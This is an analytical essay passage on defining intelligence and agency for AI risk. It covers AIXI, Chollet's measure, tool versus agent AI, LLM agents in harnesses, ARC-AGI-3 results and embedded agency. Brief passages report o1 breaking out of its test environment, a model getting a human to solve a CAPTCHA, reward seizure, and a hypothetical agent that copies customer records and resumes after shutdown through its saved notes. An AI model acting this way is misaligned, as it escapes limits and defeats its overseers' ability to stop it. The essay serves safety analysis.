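Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A chess specialist earns the full reward in the third and nothing elsewhere. A generalist earns 0.6 in each.

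| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Specialist's weighted reward | Generalist's reward | Generalist's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching colours | 2 bits | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.150 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| Chess | 5 bits | 0.031 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.6 | 0.019 |
| Total score | | | | 0.031 | | 0.244 |

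The generalist scores nearly eight times as much as the specialist, although the specialist would beat it at chess. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and repeats that action nine times out of ten. The simple program would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks higher because it can exploit regularities in a great many environments.

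This solves the problem of the chess engine if one accepts the weights. If the specialist's single skill were in the 2-bit environment, it would score 0.25 and narrowly beat the generalist. An environment's complexity also depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Switching languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but Legg and Hutter concede that this can reverse the ranking of two systems. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems and know of no elegant way to remove it.

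A more serious problem for safety is that a hacking program would also score 0.031 if the third environment were a company's computer network and the program specialised in breaking into it. Any cut-off that excluded the chess engine would exclude the hacking program too, even though Carlsmith's capability condition covers a system that excels only at hacking. Generality is one of the risk-relevant properties, but a measure of it can't replace the other four.

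### AIXI, the learner with the highest possible score

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical learner that Hutter devised before he and Legg wrote down the measure. It chooses an action roughly as follows:

1. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It gives each one a probability that depends on its simplicity and on how well it fits that history.
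2. For each action it could take, it works out what each environment might send back, what it could do next, and so on into the future.
3. It calculates the expected total reward of each course of action, counting the more probable environments more heavily.
4. It takes the first action of the best course, receives a new observation and reward, and begins again.

In the coin game, AIXI would at first favour simple rules, such as one that says the coins are fair. After a long run of double heads, it would shift most of its confidence to rules that say the coins are biased, and start guessing two heads.

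Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe the design as combining two methods. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of learning from the 1960s, makes the predictions. It learns extremely fast, making at most E errors plus an amount that grows with the square root of E, where E is the number of errors a forecaster who already knew the true rule would make. Expectimax search chooses the actions. It averages over what the environment might do and assumes that the system will pick its best option on each of its turns.

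No computer could run AIXI, however fast it was. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. We can keep finding shorter programs, but we can't in general know that we have found the shortest. The score has the same problem because it uses the same complexities. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach the true value without ever being sure of reaching it.

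AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter show that the standard form of AIXI isn't "limit computable", which means no program can produce a series of guesses about its next action that is guaranteed to settle on the right one eventually. A practical test of intelligence would have to sample some environments and estimate their complexity, as Legg and Hutter suggest.

If intelligence makes something an agent, AIXI is the clearest possible example. It plans as far ahead as its rewards extend, and no system is more general. But its strategic awareness is incomplete. It considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so none of its hypotheses contains an exact model of AIXI. It also can't act in the world, because nobody can build it. Its goal is whatever its reward tracks. Legg and Hutter remark that a perfect agent with full control over its rewards could give itself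 the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. Whether a very good approximation of AIXI would do useful work or try to seize the source of its rewards depends on how people set up those rewards, and a tester couldn't tell from its score which it would do.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance at all, because developers can give a program skill at almost any task by writing their own knowledge into it or by letting it practice without limit. In his view, the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers, and the program was no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

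He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two people have never played a certain game and one reaches a good standard after ten hours while the other takes a hundred, the faster learner is the more intelligent with respect to that game. For each task, the formula is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the information about the task that the system had when it started, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final test differs from the training. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. He then averages over the courses of training a system might receive and over a chosen range of tasks, weighting each task by how much people value it.

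Suppose two learners start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second needs 0.5, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or 1. The first counts as twice as intelligent, even though both end up equally skilled.

The two definitions differ most on a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that they wouldn't care how such a table worked if it succeeded in a wide range of environments. Chollet gives almost no credit to a table filled with enough examples to cover every situation. Legg and Hutter's answer is better for safety, because a table that could run or break into a bank would do the same damage as a quick learner.

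Still, learning efficiency helps predict what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it. A system this brittle would be easier to stop than one that adapted after each defeat.

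Chollet's account is odd as a definition of "agent", however, because it separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which does the task. When a company trains a network to play a game and then freezes it, the training procedure has the intelligence and the frozen network makes the moves. Chollet calls this split a conceptual device and notes that in real life the whole system usually keeps adapting. But a company could release a frozen hacking program, and his definition would place the intelligence in the laboratory that trained the program.

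Other critics doubt that learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence but not all of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles for testing learning efficiency, may measure aptitude for that type of puzzle.

### Goals that come from outside

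Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an ability of agents, so defining an agent as something intelligent would be circular. Their mathematics doesn't solve this problem, because it counts any rule for turning histories into actions as an agent. The rule could be a program that prints the digits of a number, or a human pressing buttons. Even a paving stone would qualify if we treated its lack of response as an action it always takes. It would score above zero, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. The formula ranks all these things but sets no minimum score for being an agent.

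Legg and Hutter's definition also assumes a goal. They allow that something might be intelligent without any objective, but reply that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequences, so they supply an objective through the reward. A forum comment on their definition, *Intelligence measures an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range*, explains that the environment includes both the goal and the system's body. A high score therefore shows that a system would do well at many goals if rewarded for them, but not what it would do without a reward. The measure also leaves out reach. Because the body is part of the environment, a learner has the same score whether its owner connects it to a toy robot or a power station.

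Chollet acknowledges a similar gap. He assumes that an intelligent system aims to produce skilled programs, but he doesn't model why it would. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes his definition as indifferent to whether a system sets its own goals.

Exam results have the same limitation. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. A model that answered nearly every Tier 4 problem correctly would clearly be better at such problems than most mathematicians. But each problem ends when the model answers, and none puts the model in charge of anything.

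Two models with that score could behave differently if the owner of a company told them to stop halfway through moving its files. One might stop, while the other might finish the job first because it predicts that the owner will be pleased. Their mathematical ability would not reveal this difference. Results on tasks that require action also depend on the harness, which a score on questions leaves out. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies a book on AI risk, reports that OpenAI's earlier model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests, which people learned by giving it a task and watching what it did.

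### Whether intelligence can exist without agency

A measure of intelligence can leave out goals even if every highly intelligent machine turns out to have them. If people can in practice build highly intelligent machines that aren't agents, they could get superhuman help with science or medicine without building anything that might seek power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports this hope less than it seems to. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign on a chess engine's evaluation of each position, the same search will look just as thoroughly for ways to lose. But the reversed engine still has an objective. Bostrom's thesis is a weaker claim than that a system could be intelligent and aim at nothing. It is also a claim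 about what is possible, not a prediction of which combinations training will produce.

AIXI offers better support. Its prediction method works without the search for rewarding actions, so removing the search and the reward would leave an ideal forecaster that never chooses anything. Legg and Hutter were unimpressed by tests of pure prediction because they thought success in the world takes more than "an insightful spectator", but for safety, people may want a system that only predicts.

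The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed something close to the ideal learner in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts: a model of the world that generates theories to explain data, and a machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would state how uncertain they were. The system would try to explain the world without trying to change it or please anybody. Researchers could use it to speed up science, or to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if so.

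This looks possible in principle, but it is easy to undo. Suppose a Scientist AI can accurately estimate how likely an outcome is if somebody takes a given action. A short program could ask it about a thousand actions, carry out the one most likely to produce a chosen outcome, and repeat. The program would supply the search that we removed from AIXI, and the combination would be an agent. Veedrac's paperclip story relied on a similar step. A developer could try to refuse suspicious series of questions or guard the system, but its safety would then depend partly on those protections.

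Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas start from such combinations. They divide agency into goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation and the capacity to plan, and point out that different systems can supply different parts. A patient in a coma has wishes, and a doctor supplies the other parts. A map application plans a route for a driver who has already chosen the destination. Planning also doesn't require a wish to carry out the plan. For example, people who want better locks can work out how a burglar would get into their house.

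These four parts correspond fairly closely to four of the risk-relevant properties, leaving out only generality, so the division is useful to testers. A company could measure a model's ability to plan and then decide separately whether to give it a bank account. But Cotton-Barratt and Douglas concede that it may be difficult to build a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it a goal of its own. The parts also depend on each other. A good planner often needs more information before it settles on a plan, and choosing what to look at is already a small action.

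The engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to the whole economy in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his picture, people get the benefits of very advanced AI from many services, each of which does a limited job, such as designing a circuit or translating a contract. Some help to develop new services, so progress doesn't require a single all-purpose agent.

Drexler shows that such an agent isn't necessary, but somebody could still build one. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his remark that he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted. The services could also form an agent when people connect them, as Carlsmith's company did when it automated its chief executive's planning with several separate programs. Keeping each service narrow prevents this only if someone also watches the connections.

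### The pressure to turn tools into agents

A "tool AI" only calculates and leaves the acting to people, while an "agent AI" acts by itself. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this separation won't last, because tool AIs will be less economically useful and less intelligent than agent AIs.

The economic argument is the stronger of the two. An adviser that needs a person to approve and carry out each step can work only as fast as that person, so a competitor who removes the person can work faster. Companies have since invested heavily in AI agents, which is consistent with the argument. Laws or customers could still require human approval where mistakes are serious, but anyone whose safety plan relies on everyone preferring tools has to explain why they would.

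Gwern's argument about intelligence is that learning and reasoning also involve choices. A scientist chooses which experiment to run, and a mathematician chooses which line of a proof to pursue. A system can improve such choices if it gets feedback on them, but not if it only receives data passively. Language models provide mixed evidence for this argument. They acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, which involves no experiments, but developers now also reward them for reasoning that reaches correct answers, which is much closer to what Gwern had in mind.

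Even if Gwern is right, his argument has shifted the meaning of "action" to include internal choices. A chess engine chooses which moves to examine further, and those choices make it a better player without giving it any aim outside the game. A system that picks its next line of proof may likewise be an agent in Gwern's sense and still have no goal concerning who controls the computer. The argument supports the claim that great intelligence requires a good deal of internal choosing, but a further argument is needed to show that such choosing leads to persistent goals in the world.

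*Tools want to become agents*, an older forum post, argues that if people ask a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, the best plan may be to put the tool in charge. The tool is one of those resources, and it is clever and perhaps able to improve itself. The argument's strength is that it doesn't require the tool to want anything. But the owner still has to accept the plan, and could ask only for plans that don't put the tool in charge. Those plans might be worse, in which case the owner would again face economic pressure to give the tool control.

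*Aren't AIs just tools?* instead claims that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven, whether or not anyone wants this. Besides the case of o1, it mentions an OpenAI model that devised a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. These cases are good evidence that drive can appear in models trained in the usual way to finish tasks. They are weaker evidence against a Scientist AI, which would be trained differently and which nobody has yet built at that level of ability.

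Separation might not reduce the total danger even if it worked. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, another forum post, suggests that tools which plan very well would speed up any agents built later, because the agents could use them. It considers the conclusion that researchers should hurry to build agents now, while the available planners are still weak. That conclusion assumes that agents are unavoidable and that early ones would teach people something useful before strong planners arrive. Even without those assumptions, a law that applied only to agents would let a company publish a strong planner without any safeguards, and a customer could then connect it to a program that carries out its plans.

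## Agents as observation–action loops, tested on a thermostat and a language model with tools

A planner connected to a program that carries out its plans and returns the results forms a loop of action and observation, which many AI textbooks treat as the essence of an agent. Under this third definition, whether a system is an agent depends on what it observes, what it does, and whether its actions change what it observes next, not on whether it thinks or how intelligent it is.

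### Sensors, actuators and the wind

The best-known wording comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, and a robot might use cameras and motors. A program receives keystrokes and network packets, and acts by writing files or sending packets.

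Russell and Norvig's simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It detects which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If it is, the vacuum cleaner sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. A table could describe its whole behaviour by listing an action for every possible history of observations. They call this mapping the agent function and distinguish it from the program that produces it. Two vacuum cleaners with the same table behave identically, even if one reasons about dirt and the other follows a fixed rule.

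This definition is too broad, because almost anything has such a table. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, point out that if an environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent. Their stricter definition requires a system to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time, to pursue its own agenda, and to affect through its actions what it will sense later. A payroll program fails because the wages it calculates don't normally change the data it receives, and because it runs once and then stops until someone runs it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrected each mistake as a person typed might pass. Whether a system is an agent can also depend on its surroundings: a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room.

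The first edition of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, by contrast, defines an agent as something that acts in an environment. Its examples include a dog, a worm, a lamp, gravity and the wind. Poole and Mackworth separate "purposive" agents, which prefer some states of the world to others, from everything else, which they call nature. The person building the model decides whether to treat something as purposive. For example, a model probably needs to give preferences to a drug-sniffing dog, but may not need to for a dog that only wanders across the scene.

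The second edition dropped gravity and the wind from the list and added a corporation. In the third edition, the section *Agents Situated in Environments* (2023) describes an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, which sounds much more demanding, but it still gives the thermostat as an example. Andrea Roli's teaching slides, adapted from Russell and Norvig, also include the thermostat among their agents. Franklin and Graesser write that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes" and concede that a thermostat meets all their requirements too.

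### The loop in symbols

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, has an exact version of the loop. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, set it out in a chapter on *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step t, the agent receives the state of its environment, Sₜ, and chooses an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The history therefore runs:

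S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The environment obeys a rule, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ with reward r after the agent takes action a in state s. Real systems often can't detect the whole state, so many versions of the loop add an observation, the part of the state that reaches the agent. In a heated room with a thermostat, the pieces would be these:

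- The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. Here it is the temperature and whether the window is open.
- The observation is the thermometer reading. The thermostat gets no information about the window.
- The actions are switching the heater on and switching it off.
- The policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is to switch the heater on below 20°C and off otherwise.
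- The reward is a number that defines the goal, such as 1 for every step the room spends close to 20°C. A thermostat doesn't need one, because its designer has already chosen the policy and it never learns.

The steps can be something other than seconds, and the actions can be physical or not. Sutton and Barto's examples of actions include setting the voltage to a robot's motor and deciding whether to go to graduate school. The notation is useful to engineers because it fits nearly any learning problem, but for the same reason, writing a system in it shows very little about the system.

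### A thermostat and a timer

Suppose the room starts at 17°C. With the heater on and the window shut, it warms by 0.5°C per step, so it reaches 20°C in 6 steps. The owner could then replace the thermostat with a timer that runs the heater for 6 steps, and on most evenings nobody would notice the difference.

One evening somebody leaves the window open, and the room gains only 0.25°C a step.

| Device | Window | Gain per step | Steps with the heater on | Temperature when the heater stops |
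|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Shut | 0.5°C | 6 | 20°C |
| Thermostat | Shut | 0.5°C | 6 | 20°C |
| Timer | Open | 0.25°C | 6 | 18.5°C |
| Thermostat | Open | 0.25°C | 12 | 20°C |

The thermostat succeeds without any information about the window because it uses feedback, which means that it measures the result of what it has done so far and continues until the result is right. Its designer only has to make sure that the thermometer registers the effects of disturbances, while the timer's designer has to foresee and allow for every one. A system with feedback can therefore succeed in conditions that nobody planned for, which is a good reason for safety researchers to care about loops.

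But a system that responds to feedback through a fixed rule can't switch to another method when the rule fails. If the open window let out heat as fast as the heater supplied it, the room would stay at 17°C and the heater would run all night. A person would shut the window. Russell and Norvig describe an insect with a similar problem. The female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again. She will repeat this dozens of times without learning that the plan is failing.

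For AI safety, the thermostat is clearly a false positive of the observation–action definition. It keeps heating the room toward 20°C, even if somebody has opened the window to cool it. But that person can turn the dial down or cut the power, and the thermostat can't detect this as interference or prevent it. It doesn't plan, since it uses only the current reading. It has no information about people and can't do anything except regulate temperature.

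A thermostat's reach depends on what its switch controls. If the same device operated a dam's floodgates, a faulty sensor could drown a village. But the device has only two actions and one rule, so engineers could work out in advance every way this might happen and make the floodgates safe without a theory of power-seeking.

### Tools in a loop

Companies that build on language models have settled on a version of the same definition. In September 2025 the software developer Simon Willison, who had once gathered 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter, announced that he would stop putting the word in scare quotes. As Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, puts it, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.)

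Suppose a programmer asks such a system to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The work might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as one that runs tests and one that edits files.
2. The model replies with a request to run the tests. This reply is only text, and nothing has happened yet.
3. The harness runs the tests and adds the error message to the conversation.
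4. The model receives the longer conversation and asks for a change to line 40.
5. The harness makes the change, runs the tests again and adds the new result.
6. When the tests pass, the model writes a closing message that asks for no tool, and the harness stops.

The goal gives the loop a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user must set the goal, but decided against it because one model can now set goals for another. He firmly maintains that AI agents lack agency in the human sense because, unlike people, they don't form their own goals or answer for their decisions.

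This definition separates two systems that earlier tests handled poorly. A language model that answers one question and stops is much like the payroll program, so it fails Franklin and Graesser's requirements. The same model in a harness passes them or comes close, depending on how one interprets "its own agenda". The model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, are identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the loop.

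Part of the change comes from error correction. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. With no feedback, it gets all ten right about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). If each mistake produces an error message and the model gets one more try with the same odds, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole task about 90 per cent. This only works for mistakes the system can both detect and undo, such as code that fails a test. It may not work for an email sent to the wrong customer.

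The loop also gives the model a memory, because its earlier requests and their results stay in the conversation. At step 30, it can use what it found at step 3. For longer-term memory, Willison suggests adding tools, such as one that saves notes and another that looks them up. Tools also let the model do more than produce text. It can request any action the harness will carry out, such as using a calculator or a company's payments system.

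The harness does not make the system intelligent. A poor model in a good harness will make poor requests more persistently. But a general model is already competent at many kinds of task, and the harness lets it keep working at them and act through tools. A thermostat also runs in a loop, but it has almost no competence for the loop to use.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation showed how much the harness matters when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The score compares how many actions the AI takes with how many people need, so it isn't simply the share of games won.

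According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another. The two headline figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, but the gap is just as striking when the settings match:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
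| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what carries over to the model's next turn. In the Standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over. One of Astra's notes gave the turn number, its position on the grid, what it was carrying and which way it faced. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it replaces a long conversation with a summary when space runs short ("compaction").

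OpenAI had complained about this kind of problem two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an official harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own measurements on Astra support the same conclusion.

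The table shows that the score depends heavily on how much the model reasons at each turn in the Standard harness, but hardly at all in the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with its reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Reasoning at each turn probably matters less in the adapter because the model keeps its earlier conclusions and doesn't have to reach them again. However, the adapter both preserves reasoning and uses summaries, so the scores don't show which made more of a difference.

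ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, which let it write and run code, and Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then another for combat and another to predict the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Unlike a thermostat, a system that can write code can add to the actions its maker gave it. The testers saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the protected environment where its code ran.

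A score near 100 per cent is good evidence of planning and of adapting to surprises. It is weaker evidence of strategic awareness or reach, because the games are small and closed, follow fixed rules and include nobody who might want to switch the player off. The gap between the columns is worrying for safety testers, because someone who had tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what the same weights could do once a customer changed the software around them.

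### The missing fast loop

In 2023 there was a good argument that language models were barely in an observation–action loop. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compared them with active inference, a theory from neuroscience. On this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and can reduce its errors by revising the prediction or by changing the world to match it. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea, but isn't, can give up the expectation or pick up the cup.

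A language model also learns by predicting, and its output changes the world because people publish it and follow its advice. But it lacked a quick way to observe these effects. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit contrasted this with moving his hand, which immediately changes what he sees. A model's words might reach the internet and enter its successor's training data, but companies trained new models only about once a year.

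Kulveit and colleagues expected the gap to close, partly because companies would profit from models that adapt quickly. They described three ways this could happen. In the slowest, a model's published output enters the next model's training data. In a faster one, a company trains new versions on records of conversations with users. In the fastest, the model learns continuously, with every exchange updating it directly.

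Within a single task, the gap has closed, as when a coding agent gets the result of its change in seconds and acts on it. Kulveit and colleagues counted web search and learning within a conversation as minimal versions of the loop, and harnesses have since made these versions far more capable. In the adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels, which would be hard to explain if it weren't learning from the consequences of its moves.

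But their main concern was learning that changes the weights, where the answer is less clear. A model that discovers in the morning that a command deletes files can use that knowledge in the afternoon only if a harness has stored it or the company has since trained the model on it. It is an open question how often and how quickly companies now train on records of their models' work.

They expected a tighter loop to teach a model more about its own place in the world, which is part of strategic awareness. Imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. To find themselves on the screens, they could look for someone with their hair colour, but waving a hand would be much quicker. A model should likewise learn about its place in the world by acting and observing the results. This prediction comes from a contested theory, and Kulveit himself says that neuroscientists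 disagree about whether prediction also governs action. But it suggests that the loop could help to create a risk-relevant property as well as give an existing one more scope.

### Is the memory part of the agent?

The system that scored 99.9 per cent in the ARC results included more than the model's weights, since the same weights scored 54.8 per cent elsewhere. To say what an agent observes and does, we first have to decide what counts as part of it.

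Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. The boundary usually falls well inside the body, so a robot's motors and a person's muscles count as environment. It marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". The rule doesn't settle whether the notes in a harness are part of the agent. The model can write anything in them, which suggests that they are, but the harness can delete them and the owner can edit them.

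Sutton and Barto add that the line can move with the purpose. In an exercise about driving, they ask whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, turns of the wheel, forces on the tyres or choices of destination, and whether there is any basic reason to prefer one answer. For a language model with saved notes, two places for the line seem reasonable:

| Question | The agent is the model | The agent is the model, harness and notes |
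|---|---|---|
| What is a note? | Writing it is an action, and reading it back is an observation | Part of the agent's internal state |
| Does the agent learn on the job? | No, because its weights stay the same | Yes, because new notes change what it does |
| Does a better harness change the agent? | No, it changes the environment | Yes |

A language model's actions are even harder to separate from its observations because the model receives its own earlier words as input, mixed with everybody else's. Kulveit and colleagues compare the model to a person who can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

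Where we draw the line around the agent has practical consequences. Suppose operators discover that a system has been copying customer records, and they shut down the running program but leave its notes in place. The next morning the harness starts a new copy of the model, which receives the notes and resumes the copying. Anyone who drew the line around the model would have thought they had stopped the agent. The wider line is much safer for planning a shutdown. A developer who wants to know whether training caused the behaviour would do better with the narrow one, and could test whether the copying continues with the same model in a different harness.

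### An agent inside its own environment

Every version of the loop so far separates the agent from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that this is wrong for any real machine, and they use two characters to explain why. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. She has no fixed input and output channels, and she can't hold a full model of the world because she is smaller than it. She can also reason about herself and modify herself.

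AIXI, the ideal learner, is an Alexei, while an AI agent on a company's servers is an Emmy. If the agent fills the disk that holds its notes, it damages its own memory through an action nobody listed as affecting the agent. If a programmer asks it to tidy a folder that happens to contain its harness, it may rewrite the rules for what it will observe next. Other copies of it may also be at work in the same network.

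Even choosing an action is hard to define for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that wants money and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten. A natural way to decide is to calculate the probability of each outcome given each action. But an agent that can inspect itself thoroughly may already know that it will take the five. The probability of taking the ten is then zero, and the calculation requires dividing zero by zero. They show that an agent that reasons by searching for proofs can do even worse. With enough time, it can prove that taking the ten would yield nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because, in this logic, any statement about what follows from an action the agent never takes is trivially true.

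This is a problem for theory more than for engineering. Engineers build robots and coding agents without solving it, just as people choose ten-dollar bills without a theory of how they choose. But it weakens safety proofs that assume an agent like Alexei. A guarantee about which actions an agent will send through its output channel provides less assurance if the agent can affect the world, including itself, in other ways.

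Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, thinks researchers have used the division into agent and environment for so long that they have forgotten it is a model. By contrast, people who describe a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump still remember that real refrigerators leak. Flint pays particular attention to a hidden assumption in the usual model of agents, that the agent's policy stays fixed while the environment changes over time.

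He lists a dozen mistakes that can follow from this. Some are about people, such as concluding that a person who has done harm can't change, and others are directly about AI. Designers may concentrate on the decision procedure and neglect the hardware and software that connect it to the world, which is roughly what happens when someone tests a model and ignores the harness. They may assume that a powerful AI must run an unchanging procedure, and so believe that humanity will hand over control at a single moment and must solve every problem before then. An AI that modelled itself as having a fixed policy might be unable to understand people's attempts to correct it.

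Flint considers the reply that the model can be extended so that some actions change the policy. He objects that if every part of the policy can change, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer apply. I think his critique succeeds as a warning but is weaker as a reason to give up the model. Most of his examples describe people forgetting something that a careful engineer could remember while still using the notation. Flint also admits that the model is very powerful and that he was still looking for a good second way of seeing the same systems. One candidate is his own definition of an optimizing system, which doesn't require a line between agent and environment.

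### Whether agency depends on the observer

Could better instruments at least settle the matter case by case? Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that they couldn't, because any measurement of agency depends on choices that the measurer has to make first. They call the set of choices a reference frame. Their argument starts from a definition with four conditions, which they take mainly from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues, and shows that each condition requires a choice:

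1. An agent has a boundary. But a thermostat could be the sensor and switch, or those together with the heater. Similarly, one can draw the line around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the choice changes quantities as basic as which policy is best.
2. An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall that falls to a wrecking ball didn't start anything. To test this, researchers draw up a model of what causes what, and whether it contains an agent can depend on which variables they include.
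3. An agent has a goal. But a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C" perfectly. One can even credit a rock with the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. To rule such goals out, we need some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or for ones that help us predict.
4. An agent adapts. A thermostat responds to the temperature, so it seems adaptive. But it always gives the same response to the same reading, so one could equally call it a fixed rule that never adapts.

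Since being an agent means meeting the last three conditions for some chosen boundary, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame. They expect this conclusion to hold under any reasonable change to the definition. They also say that their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof, that they haven't defined frames mathematically, and that nobody yet has a defensible principle for choosing between frames.

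The steps seem right to me, but calling these choices "arbitrary" goes too far. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference. It is zero relative to the driver and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road. A police officer can easily choose the road, because speed relative to the road is what endangers pedestrians. Similarly, a tester who wants to know what a product could do to its users has good reason to draw the boundary around everything the company ships, and to ignore goals, like the rock's, that don't help predict anything.

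The argument does rule out a law that requires a licence for agents but leaves scientists to discover which systems are agents. The law has to specify the frame, such as whether the harness counts as part of the system and over what period testers should look for adaptation. Otherwise a company could choose a frame in which its product is classified as a fixed rule rather than an agent.

### Adding a goal to the loop

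Russell and Norvig could fairly answer that much of this criticism mistakes their purpose. They call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. One could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after observing "2 + 2 =", but that wouldn't help anybody understand calculators. Russell and Norvig wanted a framework for designing AI systems, and a definition that covers everything does no harm there because a designer has already decided what to build.

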